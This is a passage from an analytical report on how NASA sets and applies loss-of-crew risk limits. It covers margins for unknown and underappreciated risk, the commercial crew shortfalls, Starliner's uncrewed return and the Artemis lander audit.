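The figure of 125 flights comes from the Shuttle and the three rocket families. Benjamin and colleagues found that total risk typically halved after about 40 flights in all four, which they attribute to a common policy of removing each hidden fault as soon as it appeared. A station capsule making two crewed flights a year would take 20 years to halve its risk at that rate and more than 60 years to reach 125 flights, so it would still need most of the margin for much of its working life.

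Engineers can learn about the risks of ascent faster when the same rocket also flies without a crew, but they learn much less from those launches about a capsule's heat shield or its months at the station. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) uses SpaceX's Falcon 9, a rocket in NASA's commercial crew programme, as the case for a statistical method of estimating how reliability grows.

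The Shuttle's safety did not improve smoothly. The curve fitted by Benjamin and colleagues predicts that total risk fell by about 36 per cent over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found almost no fall over that period. A schedule based only on the number of flights would have steadily reduced the Shuttle's margin until the *Challenger* accident, even though the UU risk was still about four times the known risk.

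A better schedule would reduce the margin when engineers find and fix a serious fault, and would use the flight count to check how many faults they have had the chance to find. It should also allow the margin to increase again. NASA advises re-evaluating the limit if changes to the system or its management undermine the basis for the margin, which would cover the new way of applying the foam.

### The mean and the degree of certainty

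When NASA sets a limit, it also sets how certain analysts must be that the limit is met. For station flights, it compares the limit with the mean of the calculated probability distribution for the risk. Consider two capsules. Analysts are sure that the first has a risk of 1 in 345. They think the second is probably much safer, with a 90 per cent chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000 but a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 50. The mean risk is 1 in 345 for both, so both meet a limit of 1 in 270.

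Given what the analysts believe, the two capsules are equally dangerous on their next flight, and this is the main argument for using the mean. But NASA may fly a capsule for decades, so it has a much stronger reason to investigate the second one before committing to it. A rule requiring 95 per cent certainty would reject the second capsule until tests ruled out the worse possibility.

The mean itself provides some certainty, because a wide spread pulls it upwards. Analysts often describe uncertainty with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values. If the mean of such a curve equals the limit, the chance that the risk is within the limit is about 63 per cent when the 95th percentile is three times the median, and about 76 per cent when it is ten times the median.

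This certainty applies only to the scenarios included in the PRA. Analysts can estimate a range for a valve's failure rate, but not for the probability of an accident that nobody has imagined, so demanding a higher percentile does not account for UU risk. A PRA that omits the most dangerous scenario can produce a narrow range around an estimate that is too low.

NASA would require less confidence in the margin for UU risk than in its margins for cost, schedule and mass. It sets cost and schedule reserves to give 70 per cent confidence of staying within them, and it expects margins on a vehicle's mass to give high confidence too. It treats the margin for UU risk as only a best estimate, which could easily be too small. NASA reasons that the evidence is too uncertain to support a high-confidence figure, and that exceeding a limit on the probability of loss does not stop a mission as plainly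 as an overweight vehicle or an empty budget does.

The first reason is sound, because nobody knows enough to claim 90 per cent confidence in a margin ratio. The second is weaker. Everybody notices when an overweight rocket fails to reach orbit, but a vehicle three times as dangerous as NASA believes can fly for years without anyone noticing the error. That is a reason for more caution about the probability of loss.

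### The two claims in the safety case

In the risk-informed safety case, Dezfuli and colleagues split the claim that a vehicle meets its minimum level of safety into two:

| Claim | Who must prove it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The known risk is within the safety requirement | The provider | Risk analysis by an agreed method, test results, controls on known hazards |
| The safety requirement allows for UU risk | The acquirer | Accident history of similar systems, information about the design and the organisations building it |

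NASA's leadership sets the limit on actual risk. The programme that manages the purchase derives a stricter limit on calculated risk and gives it to the company. The company submits a safety case to show that it has met the stricter limit. The programme evaluates the case, adds its own argument that the stricter limit was strict enough, and submits both to the level above for another review. The vehicle meets the limit on actual risk only if the company has met the stricter limit and that limit was strict enough.

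Suppose a company calculates a risk of 1 in 300 against a requirement of 1 in 270, using the method NASA told it to use. The company has shown that it meets the requirement, but NASA must still show that the actual risk is no worse than the threshold of 1 in 150. That is true only if the UU risk is no larger than the calculated risk. If the UU risk is three times as large, the actual risk is 1 in 75, twice the threshold. The mistake is then NASA's, because the company met the numerical requirement it was given.

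This division makes sense because a company cannot fairly be expected to prove that it has overlooked nothing, and NASA has accident records from many programmes. It would also be awkward to let the company choose its own margin, since a smaller margin makes its limit easier to meet. Under the handbook, the company's safety case must still describe what it has done in its design and management to reduce UU risk.

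The acquirer's claim about the margin is the weak point in the argument, because the company has no duty to make that claim and may have no incentive to raise it. If the programme never derives a margin, a reviewer could read a thorough case from the company and not notice that half of the argument is missing. The margin ratio also depends on time pressure and on whether cost and schedule rank above safety, and the acquirer sets the deadlines and the budget. To justify a large margin, programme managers might have to report that their own schedule was making the vehicle more dangerous.

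They may also be tempted to make the margin smaller. Dezfuli and colleagues allow NASA to relax the requirement if changes in the organisation or programme give good reason to expect less UU risk. With a threshold of 1 in 150, lowering a programme's ratio from 4 to 2 would relax the limit on calculated risk from 1 in 750 to 1 in 450 without any change to the vehicle. Better management can reduce the danger, but it is much harder to verify that management has become less hierarchical than that a backup valve works. Reviewers at the level above should therefore ask for evidence of what has changed, especially if the vehicle was about to miss its limit.

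Evaluators rate the safety case acceptable only if they can infer with high confidence that the vehicle is adequately safe. NASA officials make the final decision on whether to fly, and they should consider the rating but are not bound by it. If the evidence falls short, the two sides may negotiate over more tests, design changes, a later schedule or a looser requirement, which is the only one of these options that changes neither the vehicle nor the evidence.

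### Why flights alone cannot prove compliance

Measuring the risk by flying the vehicle and counting losses would take too many flights, although it would be simpler and would include losses from causes that no analyst had listed. A vehicle with a risk of exactly 1 in 270 has a 269 in 270 chance of bringing its crew home on each flight. Its chance of doing so n times in a row is (269/270)^n, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 808. NASA would therefore need 808 flights without a loss to say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 270.

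| Limit on actual risk | Flights without a loss for 95% confidence | Years at two flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 448 | 224 |
| 1 in 270 | 808 | 404 |
| 1 in 750 | 2,246 | 1,123 |

If one crew died, NASA would need about 1,280 flights in all to be equally confident that the risk was no worse than 1 in 270. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle never changes, while NASA's rules require it to keep improving. The Shuttle flew 135 times. Even with no losses, that many flights would let NASA rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks worse than about 1 in 46.

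A few flights can show that a calculated risk is too low, but confirming the calculation takes many more. If a vehicle's risk really is 1 in 270, the chance of losing a crew within the first ten flights is under 4 per cent, so such an early loss would be strong evidence that the analysts had missed something.

These figures assume that flights are the only evidence, but NASA also has tests of individual parts. Engineers can fire an engine or drop a parachute many times, and the results can support the PRA's estimates for those parts. However, such tests mostly confirm risks that are already listed, while UU risk tends to arise from how the whole vehicle behaves in flight.

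Near misses help to reveal unknown risks because they are much more common than losses and can expose an accident scenario before it kills anyone. NASA recommends accident precursor analysis, which examines unexpected events in flight for what they imply about safety. Finding out why a piece of foam came loose may do more for safety than another uneventful flight, provided that the programme acts on the findings.

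NASA cautions that calculated values are "not in themselves sufficient", which leaves room for other evidence. Groen expected decisions on whether to accept a vehicle to depend strongly on such evidence, including design standards, control of individual hazards, quality programmes and tests. Some of these protect even against accidents nobody has predicted. For example, NASA's rule on backups for a capsule's steering protects the crew even if analysts have not thought of what might cause a failure.

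## Commercial crew flights to the space station

NASA has applied its safety thresholds and goals mainly to the capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 its Commercial Crew Program hired Boeing to build Starliner for $4.2 billion and SpaceX to build Crew Dragon for $2.6 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024). Both fixed-price contracts required a probability of loss of crew no higher than 1 in 270 on a 210-day mission. This safety requirement lies between the threshold of 1 in 150 and the goal of 1 in 750.

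### Dividing the requirement between NASA and the companies

According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018), NASA required the companies' systems to meet 1 in 200 and relied on "operational mitigations", such as inspecting the capsule in orbit, to reach 1 in 270.

| Limit | What it covers | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 270 (0.37%) | Whole mission, counting operational mitigations | NASA and the company together |
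| 1 in 200 (0.50%) | Whole mission, vehicle alone | The company |
| 1 in 500 (0.20%) | Ascent and entry combined | The company |

*1 in 30 Artemis greatness and risk*, in the newsletter 1517, quotes a version of the requirement with separate limits of 1 in 1,000 for ascent and entry. Under separate limits, a lower risk in one phase could not make up for a higher risk in the other, as it can under a combined limit.

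If a vehicle only just meets the 1 in 200 limit, NASA's own measures must remove about a quarter of its risk. Inspections do not protect against a rocket failure during ascent, so most of the reduction has to come from the time in orbit. A vehicle that uses its full allowance for ascent and entry has a risk of 0.3 per cent left for orbit, which NASA would have to cut by about 43 per cent.

NASA made this division because it doubted that the vehicles could meet the limit unaided. Bergin (2015), in *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures*, quotes the panel's minutes, which record that NASA had carried 1 in 270 over from Constellation "to keep an even playing field". Further studies led the programme to conclude that commercial capsules could not meet that figure, mainly because of orbital debris. NASA kept the figure and promised to make up the shortfall itself. The options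 included inspecting the capsule by spacewalk or robotic arm, choosing a more sheltered docking port and shortening the stay. The panel warned that some of these measures, especially spacewalks, carry their own risks.

When Constellation's capsule could not meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, NASA loosened the limit for the whole mission. For commercial crew, it kept the whole-mission limit and took on part of the work of meeting it. This is better for the crew if inspections find damage as often as analysts assume. The companies' own limit still loosened, from 1 in 270 to 1 in 200, which allows 35 per cent more risk.

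### The shortfall in 2017

Both companies struggled to meet even the looser limit. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that at the panel's May 2017 meeting, member Donald McErlean called the loss-of-crew estimates the programme's "number one safety-related concern". He said the results depended very heavily on the orbital debris model used. He thought NASA would probably have to waive the requirement, and if so, he wanted it to do so formally, setting out the alternatives and consequences for the appropriate officials to sign. At about the same time, a NASA spokeswoman told Fox Business that the agency still expected both capsules to meet its minimum standards.

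The panel's annual report, published the following January, said that neither company seemed likely to achieve 1 in 500 for ascent and entry, and that both would find it hard to meet 1 in 200 for the whole mission. The ascent and entry shortfall was the harder problem for NASA, because it could not rely on inspections at the station to fix it. The panel published no estimate for either capsule, so outsiders could not tell how large the shortfalls were.

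Debris damage while docked and parachute performance were the largest contributors to the risk for both vehicles. The parachutes counted against both the mission limit and the tighter limit for ascent and entry. The panel encouraged NASA, in deciding whether to accept a shortfall, to consider the environment it had assumed when it first set the requirement. For example, if analysts had since come to expect more debris, a capsule could miss the limit without having become any worse.

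### How Crew Dragon met the requirement

NASA and the companies responded in part by improving the capsules' ability to withstand debris, studying how much damage a capsule could tolerate, and running more parachute tests. They also used the risk assessments to decide how to inspect the capsules in orbit and to set rules against launching when the weather would make an abort dangerous.

McErlean thought the requirement had made both vehicles "considerably safer than they might have been without such an incentive". His view is credible because he was also criticising the shortfall. The effect he described is a reason to set a requirement that builders find hard to meet. With a limit of 1 in 150, the companies might have had little reason to spend so much on debris protection and parachutes.

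In May 2020, days before Demo-2, Crew Dragon's first test flight with astronauts, programme manager Kathy Lueders said NASA was meeting the requirement "between SpaceX and the operational controls", SpaceNews reported. NASA told Business Insider (2020) that it estimated a 1 in 276 chance of losing the crew on the flight and a 1 in 60 chance of a failure that would end the mission without killing them.

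By NASA's account, the capsule met the 1 in 270 limit without a waiver, but only narrowly. Its estimated risk of 1 in 276 was below the limit by about 1 in 12,400, or 2 per cent of the permitted risk, and the uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than that. It is also unclear from Lueders's statement whether Crew Dragon met the separate limits of 1 in 200 and 1 in 500, which the panel had expected it to struggle to meet.

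The length of flight the estimate covers is also unclear. Business Insider presents 1 in 276 as the risk of Demo-2, which lasted about two months. If that is right, the risk of a 210-day mission in the same capsule would have exceeded 1 in 270, because the capsule would have been exposed to debris for longer. Lueders was comparing the capsule with a requirement written for 210 days, so the figure more likely describes a mission of that length.

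SpaceNews attributes the improvement to work on both the design of the spacecraft and the modelling of its risk. Thicker shielding makes the crew safer, but a better model may only show that the risk was already lower than estimated. NASA has good reason to correct a model that is too pessimistic. However, the public figures do not show how much of the improvement came from each, which a reviewer would want to know when a vehicle passes by 2 per cent after years of effort to bring the estimate down.

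The 1 in 276 estimate also leaves out unknown and underappreciated risk. NASA's handbook suggests that in a new system this risk is at least as large as the calculated risk. Doubling the estimate to account for this gives 1 in 138, which is worse than the threshold of 1 in 150. Crew Dragon's rocket, Falcon 9, flies regularly for other customers, which may justify a smaller allowance for such risk, though mainly for the ascent.

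### What officials thought the estimate was good for

In a February 2017 speech, NASA's head of human spaceflight, Bill Gerstenmaier, warned that "blindly striving" for a loss-of-crew figure could lead engineers to a less safe design, even though his agency was enforcing such a figure at the time. Adding a backup system reduces the calculated risk, but it also makes the vehicle more complicated and can cause unforeseen failures. He considered the estimates useful for comparing designs within the same model but poor as a measure of absolute risk, though he admitted that he had no better one.

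Gerstenmaier's warning depends on the analysis being incomplete, because analysts cannot list every way a backup could fail. If they could, the calculated risk would rise whenever a backup did more harm than good, and engineers would leave it out. NASA's own design rules call for backups in some systems, so he can't have meant that redundancy is generally a mistake. He was objecting to adding it just to lower the calculated risk.

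SpaceX faced a choice of this kind over the helium tanks in Falcon 9, which were involved in the loss of a rocket in 2016. The company redesigned the tanks, and NASA worked with it on a heavier alternative in case the redesign failed. A risk assessment that compared only the two tanks would miss other risks of using the heavier ones. The panel pointed out that they might require significant changes to the structure that supported them. If SpaceX used them only for NASA, astronauts would also fly on a rare variant of the rocket, without the benefit of experience from frequent commercial launches.

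The panel called it "absolutely essential" to adequately understand how the redesigned tanks behaved in very cold liquid oxygen before NASA certified the rocket. It was more flexible about the loss-of-crew limit. If a company missed the limit, the panel thought NASA should decide whether the risk was acceptable, given that the estimates were very uncertain. The panel considered the list of the largest contributors to the danger the most valuable product of a risk assessment, because engineers could act on it.

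The astronauts took a similar view. Bob Behnken, who flew on Demo-2 with Doug Hurley, told reporters that they looked at what was behind the overall statistics and had come to understand the compromises in the design over five years of working with the companies. Hurley said the numbers were part of the assessment but by no means all of it.

McErlean also came close to judging the capsules as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP). He told the May 2017 meeting that one has to ask whether the companies had made their systems as safe as they could while still doing the mission. He knew of no area where spending "even a small amount of money" would have made either capsule considerably safer. This is encouraging, but his remark doesn't show whether the companies had turned down expensive but worthwhile improvements, which ASARP would also have required.

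### Starliner's empty return

Starliner did not carry astronauts until June 2024, four years after Crew Dragon. Before the launch, engineers found a weakness in its propulsion system. FLYING's *Boeing, NASA Take Calculated Risk with Upcoming Starliner Launch* puts the chance that the weakness would prevent the deorbit burn, the engine firing that starts the return to Earth, at 0.77 per cent. That is about 1 in 130, twice the risk of losing the crew allowed for an entire mission. If the burn failed, however, the crew could still return if a contingency plan that engineers had developed and tested worked. To keep the risk of losing the crew from this weakness below 1 in 1,000, the plan would have had to work about 87 per cent of the time.

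Other problems began as Starliner approached the station on 6 June with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. Helium leaked, five thrusters failed, and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward. Four of the thrusters recovered, so it was able to dock. Ground tests later showed that seals in a similar thruster could swell and block the flow of propellant, SpacePolicyOnline reports. NASA and Boeing spent the summer trying to predict whether the thrusters would work on the return flight.

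On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty and return the astronauts in a Crew Dragon. NASA (2024) attributed the decision to "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence", which did not meet the agency's requirements for human spaceflight. The announcement did not mention a loss-of-crew estimate. SpaceNews quotes Steve Stich, the programme manager, as saying there was too much uncertainty in predicting how the thrusters would perform. Astronomy's *NASA announces Boeing Starliner will return to Earth without crew* reports an official's comment that NASA would probably have acted differently if it could have predicted their performance accurately. TIME (2024) opens its account of the debate with the 1 in 270 figure and suggests that officials had it very much in mind, but quotes none of them using it.

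The estimate therefore does not seem to have determined the decision, although NASA may have made calculations that it did not publish. In principle, NASA could have based the decision on an estimate. Suppose engineers gave a 5 per cent chance to a fault that would kill the crew on one return in ten. This alone would add 0.5 per cent to the risk, more than the limit for the whole mission. If they put the chance of the fault at 1 per cent, it would add only 0.1 per cent, and NASA might have accepted it. Engineers had no good basis for choosing between these figures because they did not know how the thrusters fail.

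NASA could decide to return Starliner empty without settling on an estimate of its risk, because Crew Dragon was a safer alternative. NASA said the empty return meant "not accepting more risk than necessary for its crew", which is the reasoning behind ASARP. Using Crew Dragon meant that Wilmore and Williams had to stay on the station months longer than planned, and that NASA had to take two astronauts off the next Crew Dragon flight to make room for them. Because these drawbacks were tolerable, knowing that Crew Dragon was safer was enough for officials to decide, without showing that Starliner's risk was worse than 1 in 270 or 1 in 150.

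Officials described the decision as close. Stich spoke of "a little disagreement as to the level of risk", according to GeekWire's *NASA says Boeing Starliner craft will land empty*. In the end, every organisation that NASA polled, including the technical authorities, favoured an empty return.

Starliner landed safely without a crew in September 2024, but a thruster on the crew module failed during the return, leaving only one that could do the same job. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) quotes investigators' finding that the loss of that last thruster "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been aboard.

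According to the investigators' report, released in February 2026, tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had suggested that the thrusters might overheat, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA nevertheless accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the underlying problem, "effectively mischaracterizing" how serious it was. This is an underappreciated risk in the handbook's sense, and a risk estimate made before the flight and based on the same judgement would also have been too optimistic.

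Managers were also under the kind of time pressure that, according to the handbook, calls for a larger margin. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Some people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe, as a safety case requires.

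The panel observed in its report for 2017 that NASA was paying two companies partly to avoid having to accept undue risk just to keep astronauts on the station. This worked in 2024, because Crew Dragon could bring Starliner's crew home. But investigators found that the desire for both companies to succeed had also led the programme to accept greater risk with Starliner. When NASA released their report, it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and acknowledged that this desire had influenced engineering decisions.

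Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that Starliner was "less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles", but gave no figure, and NASA does not appear to have published a final estimate to compare with Crew Dragon's 1 in 276. His conditions for flying another crew do not include a probability threshold. Engineers must understand and correct the causes, fully qualify the propulsion system, and carry out the appropriate recommendations. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, even the next uncrewed flight could still be a year away.

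### Whether the capsules are approaching the goal

To reach the goal, the upgrades that NASA's human-rating rules require would have to cut Crew Dragon's risk of losing its crew by 63 per cent, from 1 in 276 to 1 in 750. If the capsule's risk in ascent and entry is near the limit of 1 in 500, better protection from debris could not achieve this alone, because the capsule would miss the goal even with no risk in orbit.

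There is little public evidence of a programme to reach the 1 in 750 goal. The goal does not appear in the panel's 2017 discussion of the estimates, in NASA's reported comments on 1 in 276 or in its February 2026 announcement about Starliner. The latest public estimate found for Crew Dragon dates from May 2020. NASA may have a newer one in its certification records, or may be making upgrades without describing them as progress towards 1 in 750. The lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the work has stopped, but it means outsiders cannot check whether NASA is meeting its duty to keep reducing risk.

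The distinction between the levels also faded from public discussion. At the 2017 meeting McErlean called 1 in 270 both a "threshold" and "the stipulated goal", though it is neither. Fox Business described an earlier hope of about 1 in 700 as a benchmark that NASA had since relaxed to 1 in 270. The earlier figure is close to the goal of 1 in 750. If it came from that goal, readers would have mistaken a long-term target that was still in force for an abandoned standard.

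Boeing has told reporters that it has made substantial progress in correcting Starliner's faults. Correcting them would bring the capsule up to the level NASA thought it had accepted in 2024. It would not by itself be the proactive upgrade programme that the rules describe, which is meant to improve a vehicle already fit to fly.

### What the flight record can show

By February 2026, when Crew-12 launched, NASA had sent astronauts to the station in Crew Dragon thirteen times, once on Demo-2 and twelve times on regular crew rotations. It had not lost a crew on any of these flights, and it planned another rotation for late 2026. Private astronauts had also flown in the capsule. The table shows how likely thirteen safe flights would be at different levels of risk.

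| Actual risk per flight | Comparison | Chance of 13 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 750 | Safety goal | 98% |
| 1 in 270 | Safety requirement | 95% |
| 1 in 150 | Safety threshold | 92% |
| 1 in 90 | Shuttle at the end of its life | 86% |
| 1 in 12 | Shuttle's first flight, estimated in hindsight | 32% |

The record is mild evidence that Crew Dragon is safer than the Shuttle was when it was new, but it is almost no help in judging whether Crew Dragon's risk is nearer the threshold or the goal. With 95 per cent confidence, thirteen safe flights rule out only risks worse than about 1 in 5. Even if private missions brought the total to 25, that limit would improve only to about 1 in 9. Confirming a risk of 1 in 270 or lower in this way would take 808 safe flights.

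NASA reports that Crew-8 lasted 235 days, 25 days longer than the mission for which the agency wrote the limit. If risk in orbit is proportional to time, and a capsule with a risk of 1 in 276 uses its full allowance for ascent and entry, the extra days would raise its risk to about 1 in 262. That increase is small, but it would put the capsule over the 1 in 270 limit.

Crew Dragon could take decades to reach the goal of 1 in 750. If its risk halves every 40 flights, roughly the rate for the Shuttle and three families of rockets, it would need about 58 flights to get there from 1 in 276, or 29 years at two flights a year. This estimate is optimistic because the 1 in 276 figure leaves out unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk. A major redesign could reduce the risk much faster, as the Shuttle's did after *Challenger*, but the companies' fixed-price contracts give them little reason to pay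 for one.

The station is also nearing the end of its life. NASA could meet its duty to make safety upgrades and still retire the station while Crew Dragon is well short of the 1 in 750 goal. Isaacman expects demand for flights to low Earth orbit to continue after the station retires. Companies might then fly the same capsules for other customers, but the 2011 memorandum that set the goal applies only to missions to the station.

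## Moon missions and NASA's guidance since 2011

The 2011 memorandum covers only flights to the space station, so NASA needed other limits for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. On a landing mission, the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket launches the crew in the Orion capsule, which carries them to lunar orbit. There they move to a lander supplied by SpaceX or Blue Origin, descend to the surface, return to Orion and fly home. NASA limits the probability of losing the crew on such a mission to 1 in 30. That is five times the station threshold of 1 in 150 and nine times the 1 in 270 that NASA required for commercial crew.

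### The limits for the first landings

The figure comes from a March 2026 audit of the lander contracts by NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026), the threshold for the first two landings is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. If the two limits add up as risks do in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), operations at the Moon take up three-quarters of the allowed risk, and the launch on SLS, the journey in Orion and the re-entry share the remaining 1 in 120.

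NASA hopes to make two landings in 2028. If each landing carried a risk of 1 in 30, the chance of losing at least one crew would be about 6.6 per cent, roughly the same as for ten station flights at 1 in 150 each. Over ten landings it would be about 29 per cent.

NASA's Inspector General treats 1 in 40 and 1 in 30 as the agency's threshold for loss of crew on the Artemis landing missions, so people who say these missions have no formal limit are mistaken. The mistake is understandable, because the human-rating rules require the Administrator to approve such limits, and press accounts of the Inspector General's audit do not mention an approval. NASA officials also declined to give any figure for Artemis II, the flight around the Moon that came before the landings.

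The Inspector General compared the Artemis limits with figures from other programmes, which Spaceflight Now and Space.com's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (2026) report:

| Programme | Probability of loss of crew | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Moon missions | 1 in 10 | Estimated risk |
| Space Shuttle, early flights | 1 in 10 | Estimate made years later; managers had thought it was 1 in 100 |
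| Space Shuttle | 1 in 70 | Described as the actual risk |
| Artemis landing mission | 1 in 30 | Limit |
| Commercial crew, 210-day mission | 1 in 200 | Limit for the vehicle alone |

Lists that mix limits with estimates, like this one, are easy to misread. Space.com, for example, presents 1 in 30 as the Inspector General's estimate of the risk of a landing mission, but it is the most risk that NASA will tolerate. The Shuttle figure of 1 in 70 is close to the programme's record of two losses in 135 flights.

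The Artemis limit allows a third of Apollo's estimated risk. Apollo's success is not strong evidence against that estimate, because even with a 1 in 10 risk of losing the crew on each mission, there was a 53 per cent chance of six landings in a row without losing a crew.

### What the estimate for the lander leaves out

The lander is the largest contributor to crew risk on the first two landings, according to New Space Economy, a space industry website that summarised the audit. The website adds that SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship, meets both limits on current estimates. The estimates are not public, so outsiders cannot tell by how much.

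Like the estimates for commercial crew, these cover only the accidents that analysts have listed. NASA's handbook puts the unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk at about twice the calculated risk when a programme uses new technology under significant time pressure, even if its managers put safety first. The lander, Starship, fits that description. It must refuel in Earth orbit from an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights, and nobody has attempted refuelling on such a scale. Its development has slipped by at least two years since SpaceX won the contract in 2021, and NASA is now trying to speed it up.

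With a margin ratio of 2, the calculated risk of a whole mission would have to be 1 in 90 or lower to keep the actual risk within 1 in 30. If the calculated risk were 1 in 30, the actual risk would be about 1 in 10, the Inspector General's figure for Apollo. Press accounts of the audit do not report whether NASA derived a stricter limit for the calculated risk.

Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of 8 degrees. Starship is 171 feet tall, and the auditors warned that its momentum could tip it over after touchdown. The crew cabin is about 115 feet above the ground, and astronauts reach it by an elevator. If the elevator failed while they were on the surface, they would currently have no other way back in.

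NASA's design rules require systems such as the elevator to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe, and emergency equipment does not count towards this requirement. SpaceX is adding redundant mechanisms to the elevator, and NASA is working with the company on another way into the cabin. This work would be necessary even if analysts thought elevator failure so unlikely that it barely changed the total calculated risk.

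### Rescue, testing and what is practicable

Even if the mission meets the threshold, NASA must still make it as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP). Several of the audit's findings concern measures that might be practicable, though the Inspector General did not frame the audit in terms of that duty.

NASA has ruled out rescuing the crews of early missions. In its audit summary, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, the NASA Office of Inspector General notes that the agency knows it could not save astronauts stranded in space or on the surface. According to New Space Economy, officials said that the crew would need extra supplies and a safe place to wait, and that NASA would have to assemble and launch a rescue mission quickly. That could mean keeping a spare Orion or lander ready.

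Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1 in 40 risk of lunar operations comes from accidents that leave the crew alive but stranded, and that a rescue would succeed half the time. A rescue capability would then remove a risk of 1 in 160, reducing the mission's total risk from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 37. This is a substantial reduction, but it might not justify a second lander if the same money could remove more risk from the first one. NASA would need to make that comparison with real figures to claim that the mission is ASARP without rescue.

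Testing offers cheaper ways to reduce risk. Each company must land a vehicle on the Moon without a crew before it carries astronauts there. NASA does not require these test vehicles to carry the life-support system, airlock or elevator, so their mass will differ from that of the crewed versions, and astronauts could be the first to use the elevator on the Moon. But NASA has made one important improvement. SpaceX's original contract did not require its test vehicle to take off again, and when the company asked for more time, NASA obtained a test of the ascent from the surface in return.

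The timing of an analysis can also affect which safety improvements are practicable. NASA studies whether a crew could survive events such as a fire in the lander, but the auditors found that it does so too late to influence the hardware. If such a study showed early in the design that the crew needed a larger reserve of oxygen, engineers might only have to move a bulkhead. Later, they might have to rebuild the cabin and repeat months of tests. Managers could then truthfully call the change disproportionate and, under ASARP, accept a weakness that would have been removed if they had made the judgement earlier.

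In February 2026 NASA reduced the risk by changing the order of its missions. Artemis III, originally planned as the first landing, will now take Orion into Earth orbit in 2027 to practise docking with one or both landers. *What Comes Next for Artemis?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that under the old plan Orion and a lander would have docked for the first time in lunar orbit, during the landing mission itself. NASA acknowledged that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had just criticised the old mission's "high-risk posture". An extra flight costs money, but if the docking goes wrong, a crew in Earth orbit can get home much sooner than one in lunar orbit. NASA also wanted to fly more often and avoid delays.

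### Whether Artemis has a safety goal

Press accounts of the audit mention a threshold for Artemis but no goal. The human-rating rules require designers to meet criteria derived from both a threshold and a goal, so NASA may have set a goal without publicising it.

A safety goal is a poor fit for the first Moon landings. NASA defines a goal as a long-term target for "repeatedly flown missions", but the early landings will be few and may use two very different landers. Learning how Starship behaves on a slope will teach engineers little about Blue Origin's Blue Moon, which is less than a third as tall. If NASA has no goal for these missions, it has no set level of risk, lower than the threshold, where the upgrade programme can end, and no way to measure progress towards that level. ASARP would then be the main reason to keep reducing risk.

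The case for a goal will be stronger if NASA reaches the higher flight rate it wants. If the risk halved to 1 in 60 after the fifth landing, the chance of losing at least one crew over ten landings would fall from 29 to 22 per cent. NASA could set a target for the sixth landing now, before anyone knows how hard it will be to meet.

### What officials said before Artemis II

Artemis II was to carry four astronauts around the Moon without landing, so the 1 in 40 limit for lunar operations was not written for it. At a briefing on 12 March 2026, after the flight readiness review, reporters pressed NASA for an estimate of the risk. Lori Glaze, who was leading the agency's exploration programmes, replied, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," according to Space.com.

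John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets have succeeded on their first flight about half the time, and that a crewed programme that flies regularly might expect a failure rate of about 2 per cent by its second or third launch. SLS had flown once, without a crew, in late 2022, about three and a half years before Artemis II. Because of that gap, Honeycutt thought the chance of failure on Artemis II was probably higher than 1 in 50 but lower than 1 in 2. He said his team was avoiding probabilities because it had so little data.

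Honeycutt was talking about the chance that the mission would not go exactly as planned, which is much higher than the chance of losing the crew. For Crew Dragon's first flight with astronauts, NASA had estimated these chances at 1 in 60 and 1 in 276, respectively. Space.com calls his range consistent with the Inspector General's numbers, but those are limits on crew loss for a different kind of mission.

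His approach has an advantage over a PRA, because the record of new rockets includes failures that nobody had predicted. But a range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 is too wide to compare with any limit. NASA's rules call for a calculated value and a stated degree of certainty even when data are scarce, so the agency should have had an estimate of the risk to the crew, which it could have published with a wide range around it. Shuttle managers' mistaken estimate of 1 in 100 is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but by giving no figure NASA left the public unable to check whether SLS and Orion met their limits.

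The 2022 flight had already exposed dangers in Orion. NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that material had worn away from the capsule's heat shield differently than expected in more than 100 places during re-entry. Some of the bolts that connect the crew capsule to its service module had also melted and eroded, leaving a gap that let in more heat. Engineers made minor changes to the bolts and considered modifying the shield or changing the capsule's re-entry path. Uncrewed test flights are meant to find such faults, but a programme that flies every three or four years finds them slowly.

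Mistry (2026) warns in *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight*, a paper written during a NASA internship, that people can mistake the survival of one mission for proof that a system is ready for a riskier one. A single flight without a loss rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk of loss above 95 per cent. A safe Artemis II flight would also provide no evidence about the lander, which contributes most of the risk.

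### The written rules since 2017

NASA kept both the threshold and the goal when it revised its human-rating rules, NPR 8705.2C, in 2017. It defined the threshold as the minimum tolerable level of safety "for a given reference mission", so even the binding rules allow for different limits for different missions.

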